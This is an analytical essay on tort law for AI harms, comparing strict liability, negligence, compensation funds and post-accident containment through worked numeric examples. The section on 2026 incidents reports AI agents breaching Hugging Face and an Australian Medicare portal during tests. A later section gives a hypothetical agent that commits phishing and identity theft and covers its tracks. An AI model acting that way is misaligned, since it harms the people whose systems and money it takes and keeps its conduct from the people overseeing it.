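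The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes tort and insurance as alternative ways for victims to shift their losses. People buy first-party insurance, such as health insurance, against their own losses, and third-party insurance, such as liability insurance, against what they may owe to someone else. Keating summarises the economists' debate over the two. George Priest prefers first-party insurance because it can make the insured person pay part of each claim, which damages cannot, and because manufacturers can't charge riskier customers more. Alan Schwartz argues that strict liability forces consumers to buy too much insurance, including insurance for non-financial harm. But Steven Croley and Jon Hanson think liability insurance is generally more efficient for product accidents because it sorts people into narrower groups by risk.

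Much of this concerns buyers, and the passer-by didn't buy anything. Schwartz's complaint that customers pay for cover they don't want has less force when the cover is for strangers whom the product might injure. The passer-by may also have no insurance, or too little. According to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, a history of the case that shares its name, Escola received $42.60 in workers' compensation, which did not cover her medical expenses and lost wages. The jury awarded her $2,900. Her experience is a reason to make public schemes more generous, but not necessarily to prefer lawsuits, since she had to defend her award up to the state's highest court. Still, a cheap scheme is no substitute for liability if it leaves victims to bear most of their losses.

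The theories based on fairness support a different reply. If the passer-by has to insure herself, she pays a premium every year so that the robot company can go on endangering her. That spreads the loss, but it charges the people at risk rather than those who create the risk. A scheme funded from general taxation charges everyone, including people who never order a delivery. On Fletcher's and Epstein's theories, leaving her with the loss wrongs her, and the company still owes her even if her insurer pays.

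This reply seems right if she has a claim against the company in particular. But it leaves open how much society should spend on enforcing that claim. Few people would want to spend $80,000 to make the right defendant pay $500. If the only purpose is to compensate victims, the choice between lawsuits and insurance should depend on cost, and lawsuits will often cost more.

### Victims who never dealt with the developer

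A company that buys an AI service can ask for a warranty, negotiate the price or go elsewhere, but other people the service injures cannot. Escola was in a similar position, because her employer had bought the bottles. Courts at the time let a buyer recover from a retailer without proving fault, and the retailer could then recover from the wholesaler or manufacturer. Traynor thought this series of claims was roundabout and wasteful. He wanted the manufacturer's guarantee of safety to protect anyone its product injured, with or without a contract.

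Fletcher makes a similar case for compensating bystanders injured by defective cars. If manufacturers pay, motorists as a group pay more for their cars, and he thinks this is fair because motorists impose a risk on pedestrians that pedestrians don't impose on them. By the same reasoning, the robot company's customers should pay slightly more for deliveries so that the company can compensate the woman with the broken hip.

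These arguments lead to the same result for the passer-by, but they could make different defendants liable when AI harms someone through several companies in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an openly released American model, gives somebody false health information. Tran thinks it would be easier to hold the local firm liable than the American developer, whose responsibility remains unsettled. On Keating's argument, the local firm should pay because it profits from the chatbot, and the developer should contribute only to the extent that it profits too. Loss spreading may favour charging the developer, since a small firm might have few customers to share the cost. On Epstein's argument, a court would have to decide whether the flaw in the model or the firm's use of it caused the injury.

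### A compensation fund for AI

Tran argues that work on AI governance has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what should happen afterwards, especially when the victim and the developer are in different countries. Victims may not know which country's law applies, compensation standards vary, and some countries have weak courts or little private insurance. Ordinary liability insurance can help where an insurer can price the risk, but it doesn't by itself give a victim in one of those countries a practical way to claim.

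Tran discusses features for a possible compensation scheme but doesn't design one. The features are strict liability, a pooled fund, a rule that channels every claim to one responsible party, and risk sharing between states. The models for such a scheme include the layered insurance behind nuclear power and the international no-fault schemes for COVID-19 vaccine injuries. Under a no-fault scheme, a victim doesn't have to show that anybody was careless, and a single office can handle claims from many countries.

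The obstacles are considerable. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and those with small AI industries might refuse to help pay for accidents elsewhere. Minimum insurance requirements could shut out poorer countries, and Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement harder. Channelling every claim to one party is also difficult, because the firm that deploys a system may be a start-up that can't absorb the loss. Tran calls the choice of a responsible party "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". When states drafted a nuclear treaty that channelled every claim to the operator, Germany and Austria objected on principle that a negligent supplier would escape liability.

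Tran warns that state-backed compensation could let AI companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and could encourage the companies to take more risks. Tran says few scholars want the state to cover everything, except where a government is closely involved in the activity or benefits directly from it.

What a fund could do in place of liability depends on who pays into it and whether it can recover its money:

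| | Suing the developer | Fund paid from taxes | Fund paid by equal levies on developers | Fund that also recovers from the responsible developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the victim's loss | Yes, if the developer can pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays if nobody can tell which developer caused the harm | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charges those who profit | Yes | No | Yes, as a group | Yes |
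| Charges the party that caused the harm | Yes | No | Only its share | Yes, if the fund can identify it |
| Rewards extra care | Yes | No | Very little | Yes, if the fund can identify the party responsible |

Of the arguments in this section, a tax-funded scheme would satisfy only the one for spreading losses. Equal levies on companies would probably satisfy Keating as well, but not Epstein, because careful companies would pay as much as the company whose system did the harm. Equal levies would also remove most of the deterrent effect. In the earlier example, close reading of test logs costs a developer $500,000 and prevents $1m of expected harm. If 50 developers shared all losses equally, that reading would save the developer only $20,000, so the developer would skip it. Charging riskier developers higher levies would help only if the fund could observe how they behaved, and close reading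 would be as hard for the fund to detect as it is for a court.

A fund could instead pay the passer-by promptly and then sue the robot company. This would reintroduce some of the legal costs, but she would not have to wait for the money or risk losing the case, and the company would still bear the loss. If nobody can trace the harm to a particular developer, the fund could not recover its money this way and would have to rely on levies or taxes. Victims in such cases would probably have received nothing from a lawsuit.

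## Can liability limit the damage after an accident has begun?

An accident may take hours or weeks to cause its full damage, and a company that will have to pay for the final loss has a reason to limit it while it is still growing. The case for compensation, by contrast, starts from a loss that can no longer be changed.

Limiting the damage from an accident can conflict with limiting damages, the money a court awards. If a statute capped the damages a developer owed at $40m, the developer would save no money by keeping a loss from rising above that figure.

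### Decisions during an incident

In the example of the $5m release, an accident costs other people $100m. Suppose the harm builds over several days, and the developer can limit it to $40m by spending $1m at the start to shut down the system and warn the people at risk.

A strictly liable developer spends the $1m on containment, because otherwise it would owe another $60m. Under negligence, a developer that ran the $2m testing programme owes nothing whether the loss is $40m or $100m, so containment only adds $1m to its costs unless some other duty applies. A developer that skipped the tests has more reason than the careful one to contain the damage, because it expects to lose in court.

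In practice, a careful developer can't be sure that a court will agree it was careful. If it puts its chance of losing at q, containment saves it an expected q × $60m, so it will spend the $1m whenever q is above 1 in 60. But it would spend a further $1m to prevent another $2m of harm only if it thought it would probably lose. Strict liability therefore matters most in the later stages of a response, when each dollar prevents less harm.

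Negligence law can also impose a separate duty under the third *Restatement*. A person whose conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise that harm, even if the original conduct was not careless. A developer that knowingly left a dangerous system running would breach this duty and owe the avoidable $60m, but the victims would still bear the other $40m. The duty covers only physical harm, so it might not help a company that lost only money or data. A court would also have to decide what response was reasonable, and whether an engineer should have understood an alarm an hour sooner is about as hard to establish as how closely somebody read a test log.

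### The effect before release

With containment, an accident costs $41m in total instead of $100m. This changes the costs of the release:

| Spending on safety | Risk | Total cost without containment | Total cost with containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $4.1m |
| $2m | 4% | $6m | $3.64m |
| $5m | 2% | $7m | $5.82m |

With the $2m programme, the expected cost falls from $6m to $3.64m, less than the $5m the release is worth. A strictly liable developer that would have held the system back now releases it, and society gains $1.36m.

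Suppose the injurer spends x on precautions, an accident happens with probability p(x), and spending m on containment once it has started leaves harm of h(m). The goal is to minimise the expected total cost to society, x + p(x)[m + h(m)]. The best m is the point where the last dollar spent on containment prevents one dollar of harm, or −h′(m) = 1. A strictly liable injurer bears this whole cost, so it chooses the x and m that minimise it.

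This part of the ex post justification is a form of deterrence. Like the argument about testing, it depends on what the developer expects to pay, but here the developer makes its decision after the accident has begun.

Containment can also partly replace prevention. With containment, the $2m testing programme saves only $460,000 compared with no testing, down from $4m without it. If containment could hold the loss to $20m, it would be cheapest to skip the tests and rely on the shutdown.

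That plan would be risky because the developer has to notice the accident in time. If it noticed in only 40 per cent of cases, the expected cost with the $2m programme would be about $5.06m, and the release would no longer be worthwhile. A strictly liable developer therefore has a reason to pay for monitoring before the release. It would pay up to $1.36m, all it stands to gain from the release, for monitoring that caught every accident at the start.

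Negligence law comes closer to strict liability if it includes an effective duty to contain accidents. The careful developer then expects to pay $2.04m, which is the cost of testing plus a 4 per cent chance of spending $1m on containment. The developer still ignores $1.6m of residual harm, down from $4m without containment.

### When the victim can act too

Suppose the system is running in a hospital, and the hospital could itself limit the loss to $40m by spending $1m to disconnect some machines. If it could recover all its losses whatever it did, it would have no financial reason to disconnect them.

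American courts apply the doctrine of avoidable consequences here, often called the duty to mitigate. Abraham and White (2025), in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*, give the example of an injured patient who carelessly ignores a doctor's advice. The patient can recover for the original injury, but not for the additional harm that following the advice would have prevented. Under this rule, the hospital that did nothing would recover $40m and bear the other $60m. But the hospital can't avoid a harm it doesn't know about, so the developer would pay for the whole loss until the hospital found out. A liable developer therefore has a reason to warn its victims early, although a warning may also show them whom to sue.

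Some lawyers would rather divide the avoidable loss between the parties according to fault. At the American Law Institute's 2022 meeting, members rejected a motion for this approach by 36 votes to 33, and most states still refuse any recovery for avoidable harm. The hospital would make the same decision under either rule, since even half of $60m is far more than $1m.

Courts treat other people's later mistakes differently from the injured person's own. A careless driver may have to pay for the crash injuries and for any further harm caused by a doctor's mistake in treating them. Abraham and White find no persuasive reason for the inconsistency. One possible reason is that a patient can decide whether to follow advice but has little control over a doctor's errors.

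The economist Donald Wittman analysed these sequences of decisions in 1981. Visscher (2008), in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim*, uses one of Wittman's cases to explain the problem. One driver carelessly left a truck standing on a highway, and another ran into it. The court held the second driver liable because he had the last clear chance to avoid the crash. This rule gives the second driver a reason to avoid the truck, but it may weaken the first driver's reason not to leave it there.

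Suppose moving the truck would cost the first driver $10, getting safely round it would cost the second driver $50, and a crash would cost the two of them $1,000 in total. Moving the truck is the cheapest option. But if the second driver must pay for a crash, he will spend the $50 to avoid one, so the first driver can save $10 by leaving the truck where it is.

Under Wittman's solution, "marginal cost liability", the first driver owes the second the $50 cost of getting round the truck, plus any loss that still occurs. The second driver bears the loss if he doesn't take this extra care. The first driver therefore moves the truck, and if he doesn't, the second driver still avoids it.

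Visscher doubts that this is practical, and suggests dividing losses by fault where it is not. A driver who only had to swerve is unlikely to sue. Wittman suggests that criminal penalties can partly serve the same purpose, for example by fining the first driver for the trouble he causes others. Reimbursement seems easier after an AI incident, because a hospital can produce bills for engineers and replacement equipment. American courts generally let victims recover the reasonable cost of limiting their losses. If the developer had to pay the hospital's $1m as well as the remaining $40m, it would face the same $41m as if it had contained the accident itself.

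### Warnings, recalls and repairs

Some duties in product law continue after a sale. Under the third *Restatement*, a seller must warn of a danger discovered later if a reasonable seller would do so. The *Restatement* lists four conditions: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know of the danger; the seller can reach them, and they can act on the warning; and the risk is great enough to justify the expense.

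The duty to recall a product is narrower. A seller is liable under it only if a statute or regulator required a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A company that thinks a recall would be worthwhile may therefore have a legal reason not to start one. Strict liability for injuries the product causes would give the company a reason to proceed, because it would not have to pay for injuries that the recall prevented.

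Companies may also worry that repairing something will look like an admission. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Plaintiffs can use them for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. California's courts have allowed evidence of repairs in strict product liability cases since 1974, reasoning that a mass producer won't leave a product dangerous and invite more lawsuits. Under strict liability for a dangerous activity, a repair proves little that the plaintiff needs, because the plaintiff doesn't have to show carelessness or a defect.

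### Withdrawing an AI model

An AI developer's ability to contain an accident depends largely on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can switch it off, block one dangerous use or write to every account holder. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. These developers can later publish a warning or a better version, but they can't withdraw the copies people already have. They may not know who has those copies, which makes a duty to warn hard to carry out.

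If the developer in the example hosted the model, the expected cost would be $3.64m. If it published the weights and lost the ability to contain an accident, the cost would stay at $6m. Suppose either version is worth $5m to the developer. Under strict liability, it would host the model rather than publish the weights. Under negligence without a duty to contain accidents, the difference in expected harm would not matter to it. This comparison leaves out any benefits other people would get from having the weights.

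Switching off a hosted model can't retrieve data that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) has already copied, and it may leave customers without a service they depend on. Some accidents may also spread too fast or too far for one company to contain. Tran compares attacks on critical infrastructure to financial crises, in which governments have to respond quickly and together. Liability can give the developer a reason to help, but it doesn't provide a way to organise that response.

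### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers' systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Hugging Face therefore had to start limiting the damage before OpenAI knew it was involved. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

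The best-documented case began on 19 June, Australian time, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

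The portal stayed online for 88 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which took the portal offline five days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticising the late notice. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

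OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI should have notified those affected "much sooner", even if it had only partial information. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

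Strict liability would probably have done little to speed up that email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", so there was little for anyone to claim. The greater danger was that criminals would find the same weakness. OpenAI's agent had found it but not created it, so a victim of a later attack would have struggled to prove that OpenAI caused the loss, whereas a duty to notify applies without such proof.

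No such duty applied. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal requirement, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator in legislation planned for 2027. The review had only advised the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which may make them less reluctant to come forward.

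By October, before any court had held it liable, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing its records. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may pressure from customers and governments, and it is not possible to tell these motives apart from the incidents alone.

News coverage up to late November mentions no claim for damages over the Medicare access. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack, seeking a court order rather than damages. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the order would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and require safer development practices. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Business Today's *OpenAI faces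 lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes that Hugging Face is not involved in the suit. The group says it diverted staff time and money to dealing with the incident, and the court may first have to decide whether that loss entitles it to sue.

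## Would negligence give AI developers the same incentives as strict liability?

Negligence gives weaker incentives than strict liability when courts don't review a choice that affects risk, such as whether to take a precaution they can't see or whether to undertake the activity at all. For AI developers, the size of the gap depends on what courts will examine after an AI system has hurt someone. American courts have only begun to hear such cases. Law professor Gabriel Weil expects them to check only whether the developer followed known safety practices, but Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks they can also ask whether it should have released the system.

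### Weil's case against negligence

Weil has taken this position since at least 2024. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), Weil wanted the creators of frontier models to be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) was a reply to an article in which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law only a subsidiary role.

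Weil's argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) starts from the narrow questions that courts ask in cases like the SUV driver's. He says a court would check whether the company had used established safety practices and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend), but would not ask whether the company should have built the system.

Weil adds that there is no known precaution against some failures, because they come from unexpected behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In such cases, he writes in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript dated July 2026, "negligence doctrine has no purchase". The fault in the delivery robot's software seems to be one of these failures. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the manuscript in order to criticise it.

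Strict liability would also give developers a reason to go beyond current practice. Weil suggests that they might change a system's basic design, fund more research into alignment and how models work internally, or use a new model widely inside the company before releasing it. Suppose the release in the earlier example is more valuable, and the developer goes ahead with it after the $2m testing programme, which leaves a 4% risk of a $100m accident. A $600,000 research project has an even chance of finding a free fix that would halve the risk. On average, the project would prevent $1m of harm, so a strictly liable developer would pay for it. A developer that owes nothing as long as it follows current practice would save no damages by funding the project.

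Finally, strict liability spares courts the technical question of which research projects a reasonable company would have funded. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin similarly expected negligence trials over self-driving cars to become expensive arguments about obscure engineering failures, though Ramakrishnan thinks this is probably exaggerated. Trials under strict liability could still be technical, since the victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm.

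### Whether releasing a model can be negligent

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can be negligent simply by releasing a model that is still too dangerous. One could describe that decision as too much activity or as too little care in releasing models, like the cyclist's choice of the dangerous road. He finds the second description more natural but doesn't think the label matters, because courts can hold people liable for activities that nobody can make safe enough.

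He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all.

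These cases show that the claim is possible, but they are fairly different from a typical AI release. The Lords decided *Bolton* for the cricket club because the risk was small. A model that many people find useful is not too harmful for anyone to use, even if its dangers slightly outweigh its value. The release in the example was worth $5m and cost society $6m, so a court would have to find that a useful product was worth slightly less than it cost society.

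Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss claims of this kind because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or other branches of government. But he thinks AI differs from driving. Society tolerates drivers who take a longer route for the scenery, even though this puts more pedestrians at risk, but he doesn't think it tolerates the release of a dangerous AI system just because the system's behaviour is hard to predict.

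Jurors also don't hear about the economists' distinction between care and activity. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it defended a dangerous release by saying it had no way to reduce the danger.

He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence. OpenAI, for example, answered a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by describing its testing and safeguards. This is weak evidence against Weil, because a company that took precautions will naturally talk about them. If juries accept that answer, the company never has to defend its decision to release the system, which is roughly what Weil predicts.

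Negligence can affect a developer's decisions even when the developer isn't certain it would lose in court. In the example, testing costs $2m and leaves $4m of expected harm. If the developer thinks it has a probability q of losing a lawsuit after an accident, it expects to pay $2m + q × $4m in total. The release is worth $5m, so the developer holds it back only if q is above three quarters. For a more valuable release that goes ahead anyway, reading the test logs closely costs $500,000 and reduces the developer's expected damages by q × $1m, so it is worthwhile only if q is above one half.

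Ramakrishnan's argument that courts *can* find a release negligent therefore doesn't show that negligence would give developers the same incentives as strict liability. For the incentives to match, developers would have to expect courts to find negligence in most cases where a release wasn't worth its risks.

### Using the malfunction as proof of fault

Some victims have a good claim but can't easily prove it. A plaintiff normally has to produce evidence of breach before a judge will let a jury decide the case. Ramakrishnan would let her take the case to a jury by showing only that the model had plainly malfunctioned, without an expert witness or other evidence of what the developer did wrong.

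His proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. Gladys Escola used it to win her case over the exploding bottle. One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Under the third *Restatement*, the test is instead whether accidents of that type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan prefers this version for AI, since knowing who controlled a model doesn't help much in judging whether its developer was careless. Many states already have a similar malfunction doctrine for defective products.

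Under a mild form of the proposal, the jury could find for the plaintiff based on the malfunction alone, but wouldn't have to. Under a stronger form, the jury would have to find that the developer had breached its duty of care unless the developer proved that it had probably taken reasonable care.

Courts would also need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible tests:

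- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- It violated a clear expectation of safety.
- It went against the developer's own specific intentions for its behaviour.

The test based on intentions could cover too many accidents. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, criticises a similar test in the third *Restatement*'s rules on products. Developers tend to give AI safety systems goals such as "do not crash", so every crash goes against the developer's intentions and counts as a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". He is writing about strict liability, where a malfunction is enough for the claimant to win. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the developer could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful, so the tax would be lower.

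The doctrine would also help plaintiffs who can't find a suitable expert. Few people outside the leading AI companies understand frontier models as well as their developers do. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the leading independent testing organisations were founded by people who used to work for those companies and may still own shares in them. The organisations also depend on the companies for access to models, so their staff may be reluctant to testify.

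Developers would lose more often under this doctrine. Ramakrishnan expects them to keep a small but meaningful chance of escaping liability after a malfunction. If that chance were 10 per cent, q would be 0.9, and the developer in the example would expect to pay $5.6m and would not release. If the release were more valuable, the developer would have the logs read. For obvious malfunctions, negligence could then provide nearly the same incentives as strict liability, but mainly because careful developers would often have to pay.

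The doctrine would let the woman with the broken hip take her case to a jury, since people clearly expect a delivery robot not to speed off the kerb into them. But if the company persuaded the jurors that no known test would have exposed the fault, they should find in its favour unless they thought the release itself was unreasonable. Her case would then depend, as before, on whether a release can be negligent.

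### A suicide, a theft and a wrong diagnosis

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how the system fails. Under every rule, the plaintiff must prove the loss and show that the model caused it. The table shows what else the plaintiff would have to prove:

| | Negligence now | Negligence with Ramakrishnan's reforms | Strict liability for whatever the model causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model encourages a suicide | The developer failed to take reasonable care | The model encouraged the suicide (the developer may reply that it was careful) | Nothing more |
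| An agent steals to meet a user's goal | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and owed a duty to prevent this kind of loss | The agent did what would be theft or fraud if a person did it (the developer may reply that it was careful) | Nothing more, if the rule covers financial loss |
| A model gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis | The developer failed to take reasonable care | The developer failed to take reasonable care | Nothing more |

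Families have already sued chatbot companies over suicides. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. In a similar lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim in 2025, and the parties later agreed to settle.

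Ramakrishnan expects families to be able to find evidence of carelessness when a model has behaved this badly. But collecting that evidence costs money, which lowers the settlement a family can expect and may deter the family from suing. Under a malfunction doctrine, the family could rely on the record of the conversation, though it would still have to show that the conversation led to the death.

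Ramakrishnan thinks developers should not have to pay every time their model contributes to a suicide. He imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability and asks how it would respond to a depressed person. The model answers, and the lawyer later uses the information to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, or that one should.

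In Weil's theft case, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so that a careful user wouldn't notice. Weil says that under current law the victims would have to prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and that proving this may be impossible.

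Ramakrishnan argues that victims could also lose because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, even if the developer was plainly careless. Fraud law covers such losses, but it is aimed at people who deceive others intentionally, and neither the user nor the developer did. He compares the developer to a parrot trainer whose bird escapes and starts making remarks about the stock market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money can't sue the trainer, and under existing doctrine an AI agent that defrauds people is no different from the parrot. In cases like this, negligence law would give the developer no financial reason to take even cheap precautions.

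He therefore wants courts to recognise a duty of care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded a third party. The court emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Deceptive behaviour in safety tests could give an AI developer a similar warning.

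Classing AI development as abnormally dangerous might not help these victims, because the third *Restatement* requires a risk of physical harm for that category. Weil's answer is Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill he helped design. Victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have expected it. They would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The tort requirement would probably also protect the developer in the example of the lawyer, since a person who answered his questions in good faith would not normally have committed a tort.

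The gap in negligence law could also affect organisations in Hugging Face's position. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters somebody's online database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He thinks tort law currently offers the owner no remedy, although a person who did the same might be breaking federal computer-crime law.

The wrong diagnosis is a harder case. Suppose a doctor consults a model about a patient, the model suggests a plausible illness that the patient doesn't have, and the patient dies. A malfunction doctrine would do little to help the family, because careful doctors make such mistakes too, so the mistake alone doesn't suggest that the developer was careless. The doctrine would be more useful if the model had made up plainly false information. Otherwise, the family would have to show that the developer did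 something wrong, such as ignoring a high error rate in trials. Under strict liability, the family would only have to show that the right diagnosis would have saved the patient.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) suggests asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure against it. He rejects a strict form of liability for AI financial advice because many people lose money at once when the market falls, and neither the adviser nor an insurer can do much about it. Medical mistakes are usually more independent of one another, so insurance seems feasible, unless the same fault misleads doctors in many hospitals. Whether the developer could make the mistakes rarer depends on the system.

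Other scholars also resist a single rule. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation depending on the application and the type of harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against imposing strict liability on all AI.

Ramakrishnan's reforms would still leave a difference in incentives, and the wrong diagnosis is the clearest example. Some patients will die because of mistakes that remain after the developer has taken reasonable care, and a developer under negligence doesn't have to count those deaths when it decides how widely to offer the model. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer that had to count them might withhold a tool that saves more people than it harms.

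### Whether AI development is abnormally dangerous

Under existing American law, the most obvious route to strict liability for frontier AI is to treat its development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil compares it to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability is appropriate because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* also compares AI to blasting, where some debris will land in unexpected places even if everyone is careful. Weil accepts that applying the category to software development would extend it significantly, but he thinks the extension fits the category's purpose.

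One obstacle is that the third *Restatement* excludes activities of common usage. Only a few companies now build the most capable models, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers catch up. Building such models would then be harder to call uncommon. In April 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open-source models from China would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

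A court might reach the same conclusion sooner, because even a single company's activity can count as common if its effects reach the whole community, as with power lines. Strict liability would then stop applying just as the danger became more widespread. Shavell's criticism of the common-usage limit seems especially strong here, but courts that follow the *Restatement* would still have to apply the limit.

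The other obstacle is that courts generally apply the category to people who use dangerous things, not those who supply them. The third *Restatement* explains that selling guns is not itself dangerous, because the danger comes from their improper use. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court likewise required a danger "inherent in the activity itself". This fits the rule that the risk must remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. If a terrorist uses a published model to design a virus, the developer can argue that it only supplied the model and that the danger came from how the terrorist used it.

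That defence is weaker when the developer runs the system itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, running in its own tests, and the robot company sends out its own robots. A hosted model falls in between, because the customer decides what to ask for but the model runs on the developer's computers. Courts have not always insisted on the distinction. In *Schuck v. Beck*, the court found the question difficult but held Tom Reinland strictly liable for chlorine that escaped after his recycler had sold the tank.

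Strict liability could instead apply only to harm from particular capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the boundary. If a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself is abnormally dangerous, a court would next have to consider one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and then one that can find them only in simple code. He thinks the only reasonable way to decide is to weigh the danger each capability creates against the reasons for releasing a model that has it, which courts already do under negligence. But a legislature can choose a fairly arbitrary cut-off more easily than a court.

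Legislatures can also remove the other obstacles. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill under which developing, training and releasing a frontier model would count as abnormally dangerous. A court applying it would not have to decide whether the activity was common or whether the developer had only supplied the model. In its summary, the institute argues that the risk remains high even with safeguards and that victims "can't prove what they can't see". But the bill imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm, so the families in the suicide and diagnosis cases would probably still have to rely on negligence or some other law.

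## Does strict liability discourage AI uses whose benefits go to other people?

A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its system does, but it seldom earns all the value the system creates. If a doctor uses a model to recognise a rare disease, the patient may gain years of life while the developer collects a subscription fee. Most of the patient's gain is an externalised benefit, meaning that the developer isn't paid for it. As a result, developers will hold back some systems that would do more good than harm.

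Law professor Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, used externalised benefits to help explain why strict liability applies only in some areas of law. In his model, the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on how far people expose one another to risk, and on how much of an activity's benefits and risks fall on outsiders. *The Domain of Torts* likewise argues that the liability rules courts apply depend on whether the injurer was seeking a private or a public benefit. Ramakrishnan uses this point to object to strict liability for AI. He thinks large general-purpose models resemble computers or the internet, and so are especially likely to help people who never pay the models' developers.

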